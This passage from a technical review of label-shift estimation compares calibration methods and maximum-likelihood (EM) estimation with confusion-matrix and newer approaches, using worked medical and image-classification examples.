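| Calibration | 50% healthy, average probabilities | 50% healthy, label counts | 90% healthy, average probabilities | 90% healthy, label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
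| Temperature scaling | +2.7 | −65.3 | +2.1 | −91.8 |
| NBVS | +4.2 | −4.6 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| BCTS | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Vector scaling | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

After temperature scaling, counting labels lowered accuracy by 65 to 92 points at every sample size. A loss of 92 points means almost every prediction became wrong, so EM must have moved nearly all the healthy photographs into disease grades. With the same network and temperature, averaging the probabilities raised accuracy slightly.

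Temperature scaling probably did so much worse than no calibration because the network was overconfident. Correcting overconfidence takes a high temperature, which pulls all five probabilities towards 20%, far above the true frequency of a rare grade. If a grade is rare in the labels but the classifier gives it a substantial probability for every photograph, EM estimates that the grade has become common.

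With BCTS and vector scaling, the original class frequencies can be estimated from either the average predicted probabilities or the label counts, as long as both come from the calibration data. The results are the same because the fitted biases make the average probabilities match the class frequencies in the labels.

### Why NLL is a better guide than ECE

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling in 2017 based mainly on ECE, which measures only how well the predicted class's probability is calibrated. In their results, vector scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in only three of 19 combinations of dataset and network, but a lower NLL in ten. Errors in the other classes' probabilities may not show up in ECE, and they become important if those classes become more common.

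NLL is a better guide than ECE because it can reflect errors anywhere in the probability vector. It depends on both calibration and how well the outputs separate the classes. Temperature scaling and BCTS can change only the calibration, because they never map two different vectors to the same one. When both methods start from the same network, any difference in their expected NLL is therefore a difference in calibration. On CIFAR-10, with 8,000 calibration examples, the median NLL on unshifted test images was 0.292 after temperature scaling and 0.272 after BCTS. The ECE was nearly the same, at 1.00% and 0.92%.

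Alexandari and colleagues compared the two measures by picking the calibration method with the lowest NLL or the lowest ECE on unshifted test data in each trial, then running EM with it. With the fourth class at 90% of CIFAR-10 and n = 4,000, the median squared weight error was 0.0008 when they chose by NLL and 0.049 when they chose by ECE. On CIFAR-100, NBVS had the lowest ECE and vector scaling the lowest NLL, and EM was more accurate with vector scaling under large shifts. Choosing by ECE occasionally did slightly better, but choosing by NLL was usually safer.

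More recent papers also avoid relying on ECE alone. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* reports changes in NLL as well, because ECE is biased upwards on resampled data. It still uses BCTS followed by EM as a baseline. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, uses NLL and the Brier score, a squared error of the probabilities, as its main measures.

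### Where the baseline did not win

RLLS beat EM on CIFAR-100 when the shift was small and the samples were large. With α = 10 and BCTS for both methods, the median squared error at n = 10,000 was 0.073 for RLLS and 0.088 for EM. At n = 7,000, EM had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109 for RLLS. The extra data helped RLLS much more, which suggests that most of EM's remaining error came from miscalibration that BCTS could not remove.

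Class bias terms correct the average probability of each class, but EM may need canonical calibration. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class classifier that satisfies classwise calibration but not canonical calibration. When the true weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, maximum likelihood estimates them as 2.51, 0.24 and 0.25. This error is modest, but it remains even with unlimited target data.

Calibration can also add noise when labelled data are scarce. On the retinal photographs with 50% healthy and only 500 calibration examples, the median squared error in the weights was lowest for uncalibrated EM, at 0.35, compared with 0.40 after BCTS and 0.53 after vector scaling. Some of the disease grades are rare, so their bias terms were fitted to few examples. BCTS still improved accuracy more than uncalibrated EM did, by 3.8 points compared with 2.0, because EM applied the slightly worse weights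 to better probabilities.

The researchers simulated all of these shifts by resampling images from an existing test set, so the images within each class came from the same distribution in source and target. The results show how well the methods work when the label-shift assumption is true, not how often it is true in practice. For MNIST and the CIFAR collections, the researchers also always used equal numbers of labelled source images and unlabelled target images, so the results cannot show which kind is more useful to collect.

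The comparison with BBSE and RLLS is also incomplete, because it covers the class weights but not the accuracy of retrained networks. Alexandari and colleagues avoided retraining because it takes a lot of computing and because class weights have little effect on deep networks. They also applied the BBSE and RLLS weights directly to the networks' probabilities. They left out those results but report that EM with bias-corrected calibration performed best there too.

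## Why does maximum likelihood usually need less data than the confusion matrix?

Maximum likelihood label shift (MLLS), which the EM algorithm computes, uses all the probabilities the classifier assigns to each target input. A hard confusion matrix uses only the predicted class, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. Garg and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy of MLLS to the extra information in these probabilities, which is reliable only if they are close to calibrated.

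### One framework for both methods

Let z be any summary of an input, such as its predicted class. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class is the same in source and target, so

q(z) = Σ_y p(z, y) w(y)

The labelled source data give p(z, y), and the unlabelled target data give q(z). The task is to find class weights that make the reweighted source distribution of z match q(z). Garg and colleagues point out that a method in this framework requires choosing a summary z and a way to match the two distributions.

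BBSE with a hard confusion matrix takes the predicted class as z and solves the K equations directly. MLLS takes the whole vector f(x) as z. A neural network outputs a different vector for almost every input, so there are far too many equations to solve one by one. MLLS instead minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log Σ_y p(z, y) w(y)]

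The first term does not depend on the weights, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second term, which is the average log-likelihood.

To compute the likelihood, MLLS needs p(y|z), the frequency of each class among source inputs with output vector z. It uses z itself for these frequencies. By definition, the two are equal if the classifier is canonically calibrated.

### The same information gives the same estimate

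MLLS can also work with only a confusion matrix, using the true class frequencies within each predicted class in place of the classifier's outputs. In the medical example, the disease frequency is 0.471 among flagged patients and 0.024 among the others. With these values, the likelihood is highest at a new disease frequency of 30%, which is also the BBSE estimate.

When z has only a few possible values, the likelihood is highest if the predicted share of each value equals its observed share. BBSE solves these same equations, so the two estimates can differ only when BBSE gives a negative frequency, which maximum likelihood does not allow. In experiments, Garg and colleagues found that MLLS with a hard confusion matrix performed about as well as BBSE, so the advantage of ordinary MLLS cannot come from the likelihood formula alone.

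### What the predicted class leaves out

Suppose that the medical test also distinguishes strong findings from weak ones, and that the classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients:

| Finding | Share of sick patients | Share of healthy patients | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 1% | 98.4% |
| Weak | 20% | 9% | 69.0% |
| None | 20% | 90% | 18.2% |

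The predicted class is "sick" for both strong and weak findings. The hard confusion matrix therefore records that the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, as before. If these rates are known exactly, the standard errors of the estimated disease frequency with 1,000 target patients are, in percentage points:

| True frequency in the target | Hard matrix | Soft matrix | Maximum likelihood |
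|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.09 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

When 30% of patients are sick, the choice of method hardly matters. At 1%, the hard matrix would need more than four times as many patients to be as precise as maximum likelihood. The classifier flags about 107 of the 1,000 patients, but only 8 of those are sick, so chance variation in the number of false positives can easily hide a change in the number of sick patients. Strong findings are more informative, because about 6 of the 16 patients who have one are sick. Maximum likelihood gives these patients much more influence on the estimate. The soft matrix distinguishes them too, but it uses only the average output, in which a strong finding counts for less than it should.

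With two classes, Tasche shows that no unbiased method can do better than maximum likelihood in large samples if the distribution of each class is known. The variance of the estimated frequency is then approximately

q²(1 − q)² / (m · Var(η))

where m is the number of target inputs and Var(η) is the variance of the correct target probability across those inputs. Merging different inputs into one category can only lower Var(η) or leave it unchanged, so it cannot make the estimate more precise. Tasche also compares maximum likelihood with a method that uses only the average of a single feature. The gain from maximum likelihood was large when one class was much more common than the other, and moderate when the classes were almost equally common.

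A better classifier can help more than a better estimation method. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) reports simulations with 500 target inputs, 20% of them positive, and unlimited source data. When the classes overlapped heavily, the 90% confidence interval was on average 19.1 percentage points wide for the adjusted count (the two-class version of BBSE) and 15.1 for maximum likelihood. When the classes were further apart, the widths were 8.5 and 7.4. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the adjusted count would need roughly 60% more target data to match maximum likelihood in the first case and roughly a third more in the second.

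More data reduce the error of both methods at the same rate. *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem in non-parametric settings* (2020) proves that retraining a two-class classifier with BBSE weights reduces its error at the best possible rate as the datasets grow. Maximum likelihood can therefore reduce the amount of data needed only by a constant factor.

These comparisons mostly assume plenty of labelled source data. When source and target data are both limited, maximum likelihood is not necessarily the most precise method. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) proposes an alternative whose advantage was largest when target examples far outnumbered source examples.

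### When maximum likelihood finds the true weights

With unlimited target data, MLLS finds the true weights if the classifier is canonically calibrated and no class's distribution of outputs is a linear combination of the others'. Garg and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, the MLLS estimate converges to the true weights as the target sample grows.

For a calibrated classifier, the output distributions of the classes are linearly independent exactly when the soft confusion matrix is invertible. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is an average over all source examples, where each example of class j contributes fᵢ(x) and every other example contributes zero. Among examples with the same output vector, a share fⱼ(x) belongs to class j, so the entry equals the average of fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x) over the whole source. Such a matrix is singular only if some weighted sum of the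 outputs, with weights not all zero, is zero for every input. The output distributions are then linearly dependent too.

MLLS therefore needs the same invertibility condition as soft BBSE, and calibration as well.

### An example with two normal distributions

Garg and colleagues use an example to show how miscalibration distorts the estimate. Classes 0 and 1 are equally common in the source data. The input x is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 in class 0 and −1 in class 1.

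The classifier checks only whether x is at least 0. It gives class 0 probability 1 − c if x is at least 0, and c otherwise. Let a be the chance that x is at least 0 in class 0, which is 0.841 here. By symmetry, this chance is 1 − a in class 1, so the classifier is calibrated if c is 0.159.

If class 0 makes up a share α of the target, the share of target inputs with x at least 0 is

t = αa + (1 − α)(1 − a)

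For a candidate share s of class 0, the average log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

t log[(1 − c)s + c(1 − s)] + (1 − t) log[cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

The two brackets add up to 1, so the maximum occurs where the first one equals t. Solving for s gives the estimate (t − c)/(1 − 2c), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the true share α and simplifying gives

error = (1 − 2α)(1 − a − c) / (1 − 2c)

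The formula printed by Garg and colleagues appears to swap c and 1 − c. It is also four times as large because it adds the errors in both class weights.

Suppose α is 0.9 and c is 0.05, so the classifier is 95% confident but right only 84.1% of the time. Then the share t is 0.773, and the estimated share of class 0 is 0.803 instead of 0.9. The error is proportional to 1 − a − c, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and to 1 − 2α, which measures the shift. The error is zero if the classes are still equally common in the target.

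An overconfident classifier pulls the estimate towards the source frequencies, and an underconfident one pushes it too far from them. With c = 0.25, the formula gives a share of 1.05, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 1, which would mean that every target input belongs to class 0. The confusion matrix gives (0.773 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) = 0.9 for any c below one half, because the predicted classes don't change with c in that range.

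### Sampling error and miscalibration error

With a finite target sample, chance adds to the error from miscalibration. Garg and colleagues prove a bound that, in simplified form, is

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ) · (A/√m + B · E(f))

Here A and B are constants, m is the number of target inputs, and E(f) is the root mean square calibration error on the source, measured over the whole probability vector. The number σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the target, and it is small when some change in the weights would barely affect the likelihood. The proof also assumes that no target input is nearly impossible under the estimated or the true weights.

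More target data reduce only the sampling error, A/√m. In the example with c = 0.05, increasing the number of target inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 1.5 to 0.5 percentage points, but the estimate is still about 9.7 points too low on average.

To reduce E(f), developers need labelled source data and a suitable calibration method. With n labelled examples, E(f) is at most the smallest error the method could achieve with unlimited data, plus a term proportional to 1/√n. If the method can calibrate the classifier perfectly, the total error shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√n, similar to the rates for BBSE and RLLS. Otherwise, some error remains however much data developers collect.

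A confusion matrix avoids this remaining error, but grouping inputs by predicted class also lowers σ, which magnifies the sampling error.

### Experiments with finer and coarser outputs

Garg and colleagues tested the theory on the two normal distributions and on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections. For the normal distributions, they gave MLLS the true probabilities. For the images, they calibrated neural networks with bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) on held-out data and used the same data to measure the confusion matrices.

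MLLS estimated the class weights with 2 to 10 times lower mean squared error than the confusion-matrix methods, and its advantage was largest for the largest shifts. If squared error is inversely proportional to the amount of target data, a tenfold reduction is equivalent to having ten times as much target data. This conversion is only approximate for the image experiments, because noise in the labelled data also contributes to the error.

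In a separate experiment on the normal distributions, they sorted inputs into equal-sized bins and replaced each true probability with its average within the bin, which kept the outputs calibrated but made them less detailed. With more bins, the error fell and the smallest eigenvalue rose. With a hard confusion matrix, the eigenvalue was 0.195, well below its value with four or more bins.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that more detailed outputs make the estimate more precise, because it varied the detail while keeping the outputs calibrated. But it relied on the true probabilities, which are never available in practice. Garg and colleagues note that with a fixed amount of source data, using more bins could cause overfitting and worsen calibration.

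### Contaminated target data and imperfect probabilities

Real target data may include inputs that belong to none of the source classes, such as blank or corrupted X-rays. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that a small amount of such contamination has a limited effect on maximum likelihood. Suppose that a share λ of the target comes from an arbitrary other distribution, and let q be the class frequencies among the remaining inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

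‖q̂ − q‖₁² ≤ C · [λ + (K log(m/K) + ξ)/m]

where K is the number of classes, and C depends on how well separated they are. A similar bound holds if a fixed fraction of the inputs are outliers. Both bounds assume that the classifier outputs the true source probabilities p(y|x), and that no class's distribution of inputs is a linear combination of the others'.

With two classes and 1,000 target inputs, K log(m/K)/m is about 0.012, so contamination well below 1% makes little difference to the bound. With 100,000 inputs the term is only about 0.0002, so even 1% contamination dominates the bound, and collecting more target data does not remove its effect.

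Lecestre also drops the assumption of perfect probabilities for uncontaminated target data. The bound then includes the average difference between the classifier's outputs and the true probabilities, multiplied by the largest ratio of target to source frequency. Another term measures how far the outputs would distort the source frequencies. This result requires an invertible confusion matrix and a further condition that should hold if the outputs are close to the true probabilities.

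If the classifier is canonically calibrated, both error terms disappear, and the estimate converges as fast as it would with the true probabilities, though possibly with a much larger constant. Classwise calibration removes only the distortion term, so it does not guarantee that the estimate converges to the true frequencies.

These bounds are too loose for planning a study. One constant in the proof is 2.1 million, so with ten classes the underlying inequality is uninformative until the target contains hundreds of millions of inputs. Lecestre presents the results as support for the 2002 EM paper's observation that EM was more robust than the confusion matrix. But the results are upper bounds on the error of maximum likelihood, so they do not show that a confusion matrix would do worse on the same data.

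### When the confusion matrix is the better choice

*Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes MLLS as more accurate than BBSE and RLLS but highly dependent on the calibration method. For example, suppose that in the test with strong and weak findings, 1% of target patients are sick and the classifier outputs 95% for strong findings instead of the correct 98.4%. Maximum likelihood then estimates that nobody is sick, even with unlimited target data. If the classifier outputs 99%, the estimate is about 1.7%. The hard confusion matrix gives the correct 1% in both cases.

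The error is so large because an output of 95% implies that strong findings are about three times as common among healthy patients as they really are. At that rate, we would expect more strong findings from healthy patients alone than the target contains. Strong findings heavily influence the maximum likelihood estimate when the disease is rare, so the classifier's probability for them must be accurate.

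The confusion matrix has to be measured on the same labelled examples used for calibration, so a shortage of them does not by itself favour the matrix. Suppose the developer has 250 sick and 250 healthy patients, and calibrates the classifier by counting how many patients of each class have each finding. At a true frequency of 1%, sampling noise among the healthy patients adds a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points to the hard-matrix estimate and 1.1 to the maximum likelihood estimate. Both figures are rough, because only two or three of the 250 healthy patients would have a strong finding.

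The confusion matrix is the better choice when the labelled data are good enough to measure it well but calibration still leaves a substantial error. This can happen if the calibration method is too simple, or if the developer calibrated the classifier on older or less representative data than the data used for the matrix. Its advantage grows with the size of the target sample, because the sampling error shrinks while the miscalibration error stays the same. In the example with strong and weak findings, maximum likelihood has the lower mean squared error for 1,000 patients if miscalibration shifts its estimate by less than about 1.2 percentage points. For 100,000 patients, the limit is 0.12 points.

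## Have newer methods beaten the calibrated maximum likelihood baseline?

Some newer methods estimate class frequencies better than EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), but none has done so across all settings. The clearest improvements come from an incremental method on two image collections and a kernel density method on two-class data. EM with BCTS is still among the best methods for correcting individual probabilities. Other reported gains are harder to interpret because their baseline may have lacked class bias terms.

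### Better equations instead of calibration

BBSE works without calibration, but it discards information and so needs more data. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, look for linear equations that keep more of that information. For any function h of the input, label shift implies that weighting the source examples by class makes their average of h equal the target average:

(1/n) Σ w(yₖ) h(xₖ) = (1/m) Σ h(xₖ)

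The left side covers the n source examples, and the right side covers the m target inputs. With K classes, h has K − 1 components, and requiring the weights to average 1 over the source gives the last equation. Using the classifier's probabilities as h gives soft BBSE. The equation holds even if the probabilities are miscalibrated, but a badly chosen h makes the estimate noisy.

The choice of h can greatly affect the standard error. In the example with strong and weak findings, h could be 1 for a strong finding and 0 otherwise. If 1% of 1,000 target patients are sick, the standard error is then 0.67 percentage points, the same as for maximum likelihood and less than half that of the hard confusion matrix. If 30% are sick, it is 2.09 points, no better than the hard matrix. The best h therefore depends on the frequencies we are trying to estimate. ELSA derives its h from semiparametric theory,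 which is used to find precise estimators without assuming a particular form for p(x|y).

Tian and colleagues report that ELSA has lower errors than BBSE, RLLS and uncalibrated maximum likelihood. Against calibrated maximum likelihood, they claim only that its errors are competitive and that it takes less computation. They also point out that the baseline's results depend on which calibration method the user picks, a choice ELSA doesn't require. The saving in computation is small compared with the computation needed to train a network, since BCTS fits only 11 numbers for ten classes.

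Chow proves a stronger result for a different semiparametric estimator, SELSE. In large samples, SELSE has the smallest variance within a family that includes both EM and the confusion-matrix methods. This guarantee doesn't quantify the advantage at ordinary sample sizes.

### Adding a prior over the class frequencies

Maximum likelihood can give extreme estimates when the target sample is small or there are many classes. A Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible class frequencies, makes the estimates less extreme. It changes only the averaging step of EM:

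q_new(i) = (αᵢ − 1 + Nᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ − 1 + Nⱼ)

Nᵢ is the sum of the corrected probabilities for class i, as before. The αᵢ are the prior's parameters, and αᵢ − 1 acts like a number of imaginary examples of class i, so setting every αᵢ to 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and Murphy, 2022) uses such a prior because its labels combine the class with other attributes, which makes the number of labels large.

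In the small clinic where the test flags 4 of 50 patients, the maximum likelihood estimate of the share who are sick is 0%. Setting α to 2 for both classes adds one imaginary sick patient and one imaginary healthy one, which raises the estimate to 5.5%. If the test flagged 400 of 5,000 patients, the same prior would raise it to only 0.1%. The prior has more influence when there are many classes, because it adds an imaginary example for each one. With 100 classes and 1,000 target inputs, these examples add 10% to the sample.

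The best-known version is MAPLS, by Ye and colleagues, which uses the same α for every class. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) reports that MAPLS outperformed BBSE and RLLS on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. That comparison does not show that MAPLS beats EM with BCTS.

Hu and Barria's own method, FMAPLS, estimates a separate α for each class along with the class frequencies. They trained classifiers on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, and report a Kullback-Leibler divergence up to 40% lower than state-of-the-art baselines achieved. That figure is the largest improvement over a group of methods, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain over calibrated EM.

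FMAPLS also has a theoretical weakness. One version finds α by gradient ascent on the Dirichlet density at the current frequencies. This density has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the αᵢ increase in proportion to the frequencies. The strength of the prior therefore depends partly on the size and number of gradient steps. Hu and Barria replace the gradient with a faster approximation that needs no learning rate, but its accuracy still depends on a parameter they have to set.

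### Penalising overconfidence during training

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, keep the usual likelihood but change how the classifier is trained. For each training example, their method, VRLS, minimises

−log p̂(y|x) + ζ Σᵢ p̂(i|x) log p̂(i|x)

The first term is the usual loss, and the second penalises confident outputs, with a strength set by ζ. After training, VRLS estimates the class weights by maximum likelihood.

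The penalty can counteract overconfidence, but it would distort a classifier that was already calibrated. With two classes and ζ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 88% for a true probability of 90%, and 1.7% for a true probability of 1%. The second error matters more for label shift because it makes a rare class look much more common than it is. Wu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each class, so this problem would not show up in their experiments.

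On MNIST and CIFAR-10, VRLS estimated the class weights more accurately than maximum likelihood at every reported shift size and sample size. However, the VRLS paper describes no BCTS step for the maximum likelihood baseline, so the gain may only show that some calibration is better than none.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 20% comes from a different experiment, in which several computers train a shared model without exchanging their data. VRLS weights gave an average accuracy of 75.2% on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, compared with 57.7% for the best alternative. The alternatives were general methods for distributed training, not other ways of estimating class weights.

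### Updating the frequencies one input at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* gives its baseline a fairer test. Its method, LEIP, counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities:

1. Select the target inputs with the most confident predictions, and use the shares of the predicted classes as the first estimate. The share of inputs selected equals the classifier's lowest recall for any class on labelled source data.
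2. Take the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. Use Bayes' rule to correct each output with the current frequencies, add its most probable class to the count, and update the frequencies.
3. Correct all the original outputs with the final frequencies, and count the most probable classes once more.

The paper tests EM and LEIP with the same four calibration methods. It also computes the source frequencies both from average probabilities and from label counts. The table gives the mean squared error of the class weights on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000. The BCTS columns use average probabilities. Smaller values of α mean larger shifts.

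| α | Labelled examples | EM, BCTS | LEIP, BCTS | EM, temperature scaling and label counts | LEIP, temperature scaling and label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.97 | 3.83 | 2.68 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 2.81 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.72 | 2.28 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.94 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

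LEIP beats EM in every row, but the choice of calibration often matters more. With 1,000 labelled examples and α = 1, switching EM from BCTS to temperature scaling with label counts reduces the error by 73%, while switching from EM to LEIP reduces it by 39%. Under the largest shifts, vector scaling helps most. With 2,500 labelled examples and α = 0.1, it reduces EM's error from 3.16 to 0.89, compared with 0.78 for LEIP.

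Temperature scaling with label counts worked well on CIFAR-10 but ruined accuracy on retinal photographs, probably because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class. With balanced classes, label counts can be almost exactly right, while BCTS adds noise by fitting its constants to a small sample. The same shortcut would be dangerous if some classes were rare in the source.

LEIP also depends on a classifier that is nearly always right. In the medical example with 10% of patients sick, "healthy" is the most probable class for everyone, so LEIP's last step would count no sick patients, even if it started from the correct frequencies. EM doesn't have this problem because it averages the probabilities.

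### Evidence from quantification

Quantification researchers have tested EM on many more kinds of classifier. Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani published a critical reassessment of EM in 2021, and Moreo cites their work as evidence that the method is extremely sensitive to the quality of its input probabilities.

Researchers also run competitions, including LeQua 2022 and LeQua 2024. A standard test, described in the LeQua 2022 overview, is to draw the target class frequencies at random and then sample examples to match them. Moreo used this procedure on ten two-class datasets with 1,473 to 5,473 examples each. For each dataset, he trained four types of classifier and drew 100 target samples of 250 examples, with the share of positives ranging from 0 to 100%.

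KDEy, a method that Moreo describes as a top performer in recent evaluations, had the lowest frequency errors on average. It estimates how the classifier's outputs are distributed within each class by placing a small smooth bump at the output of every labelled example and averaging the bumps. It then looks for the mixture of these distributions that is closest to the target in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which amounts to maximising

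Σₖ log Σᵢ q(i) p̂(f(xₖ)|i)

where p̂(f(xₖ)|i) is the estimated density of the output f(xₖ) in class i. KDEy is therefore a form of maximum likelihood that learns what the outputs mean from labelled data, instead of assuming that they are calibrated.

This helps most with naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities are often far too extreme. On a dataset of spam emails, KDEy's average frequency error with naive Bayes was 2.4 percentage points, the same as for the soft confusion matrix. Plain counting, EM and EM with BCTS all had errors of 11.9 points. EM probably made no difference because almost all the outputs were close to 0 or 1, and BCTS did not fix them. With a neural network on the yeast dataset, EM with BCTS had a slightly lower error than KDEy, 4.4 points against 4.6.

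### Why frequencies, calibration and accuracy are linked

Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for calibration, class frequency estimation, or predicting the classifier's accuracy on unlabeled target data would also solve the other two tasks.

We can use a perfect frequency estimator to calibrate a classifier by applying the estimator separately to each group of target inputs with the same classifier output. The share of positives in each group is its calibrated probability.

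A perfect frequency estimator can also be used to calculate accuracy. In the medical example with 30% of patients sick, the test flags 31% of patients, of whom 77.4% are sick, while 8.7% of the other 69% are sick. The test's accuracy is therefore 0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.913, or 87%. Conversely, if an accuracy predictor gives 77.4% for flagged patients and 91.3% for the others, the share of sick patients is 0.31 × 0.774 + 0.69 × 0.087, or 30%.

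The proofs require a method that is perfect on every subset of the target, which is far more than any real method achieves. When a group of inputs has identical outputs, those outputs contain no information about how many inputs belong to each class, so EM and confusion matrices cannot estimate it. Moreo's experiments confirm that the conversions lose accuracy. When he used EM to predict classifier accuracy in this way, the predictions were worse on average than assuming the accuracy had not changed.

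### Three scores, three rankings

A method can estimate class frequencies well but individual probabilities badly. The table gives average ranks (lower is better) from Moreo's label-shift experiments. The ranking by frequency error covers 13 methods, and the other two rankings cover 16.

| Method | Frequency error | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM with BCTS | 4.59 | 5.48 | 4.61 |
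| EM alone | 4.87 | 5.71 | 4.97 |
| KDEy | 4.09 | 9.21 | 8.15 |
| Soft confusion matrix | 4.50 | 8.79 | 8.07 |
| LasCal | 8.14 | 7.11 | 8.99 |
| DMCal | – | 5.77 | 4.40 |

KDEy and the soft confusion matrix rank poorly on calibration partly because of how Moreo converted them into calibration methods. He sorted the target outputs into five bins and estimated the class frequencies separately in each. A user would more naturally estimate the frequencies once and then apply the Bayes correction. Moreo's new method, DMCal, is closer to this, since it estimates the frequencies by matching histograms of the outputs and then applies Bayes' rule within each bin. Its probabilities are about as good as those from EM with BCTS.

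LasCal chooses the temperature that minimises calibration error on the target data, which it estimates without labels by assuming label shift. It was the best of the four specialised calibration methods in the comparison and did especially well with naive Bayes. But changing the temperature cannot move a two-class probability across 0.5, so LasCal could not raise a flagged patient's probability from 0.471 to the correct 0.774.

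Running EM after LasCal gave worse calibration on average than either method alone. EM needs probabilities calibrated on the source, but LasCal has already adjusted them for the target.

LasCal's frequency errors are hard to reconcile with its calibration errors. Moreo's calibration error averages the squared gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency over bins, so it cannot be smaller than the squared error of the overall average probability. With logistic regression on the yeast dataset, averaging LasCal's probabilities gave a typical frequency error of 0.162, which implies a calibration error of at least 0.026. The reported calibration error is 0.011, so the two experiments probably used LasCal differently.

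Methods can rank differently again when compared by accuracy. In the LEIP experiments, correcting the probabilities made no significant difference to accuracy under smaller shifts. Under the largest shifts, it raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes). The paper concludes that current corrections do not reliably improve classifiers. But, as with roads in the Landsat study, lower recall for rare classes is not evidence that the corrected probabilities are wrong.

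### Which method to use

With about ten well-separated classes and several thousand labelled examples, EM with BCTS or vector scaling remains a good default, and vector scaling is worth trying when the shift may be large. LEIP may give better estimates of the class frequencies, but the evidence comes from one paper and two image collections. LEIP still corrects the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and that step also needs good calibration.

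With around 1,000 labelled examples or fewer, class bias terms can add more noise than they remove. If the source classes are equally common, temperature scaling with the known source frequencies may be better. If some are rare, the bias terms are still safer.

For two classes, EM with BCTS is the better-tested choice when the individual probabilities matter, but KDEy or a soft confusion matrix is safer for estimating class frequencies when the classifier's outputs are very extreme or calibration has clearly failed on held-out data.

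A Dirichlet prior is a sensible addition to EM when there are hundreds of classes or the target sample is small, because it prevents a class's estimated frequency from falling to zero by chance. It changes only the averaging step, so it can be combined with BCTS. How much it improves on EM with BCTS is still uncertain, and a strong prior can hide a real shift.

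## Can a shift be detected and followed over time, and how uncertain is the estimate?

A change in class frequencies alters how often a classifier makes each prediction, so we can detect it without labels. The size of the change is harder to estimate. With 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 unlabelled target patients, the 95% confidence interval for the disease frequency in the medical example is about 24% to 36%. If the frequencies are still changing, older target data become misleading.

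### A likelihood ratio test

To detect a shift, Saerens and colleagues measure how much better the estimated target frequencies fit the target data than the source frequencies do. Under the source frequencies every class weight is 1, so twice the difference in log-likelihood is

G = 2 Σₖ log Σᵢ ŵ(i) p(i|xₖ)

where ŵ(i) is EM's estimate of the class weight. If the frequencies have not changed, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, because K frequencies that add up to 1 leave only K − 1 free to vary. With two classes, chance alone pushes G above 6.63 in 1% of samples.

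In the medical example, where the test flags 310 of 1,000 target patients, G is 118, so the shift is unmistakable. For the much weaker test that flags 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the same rise from 10% to 30% sick gives a G of 1.6, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 20% of the time without any shift. The frequencies may still have changed, because at the 5% level the weak test's results are compatible with any disease frequency from 0 to 61%.

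On the artificial Ringnorm data, with 1,000 test examples, the result was significant at the 1% level in all ten runs of each of the eight shifted settings, and in none of the ten runs without a shift. But these shifts were easy to detect, because even the smallest was 10 percentage points, or about five standard errors for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Ten runs are also too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 1%.

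G follows the chi-square distribution only if the classifier is calibrated on the source data. With the temperature-scaled medical classifier and the disease frequency from the labelled data, G for 1,000 patients is about 1,400 even without a shift, because EM estimates that every patient is sick.

The test also doesn't account for sampling error in the source data, which matters when the target sample is much larger than the source sample. Suppose a developer calibrates the classifier by counting findings in 1,000 labelled patients, then tests 100,000 target patients. The share of flagged patients in the labelled sample is typically off by 1.2 percentage points, but the test allows a difference of only 0.3 points. When there is no shift, the test would therefore give a false alarm about 80% of the time.

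### Comparing the predictions on two samples

Lipton and colleagues detect a shift by comparing the classifier's predictions on held-out source data with its predictions on target data. Under label shift, if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, the proportions of predicted classes change if and only if the class frequencies do.

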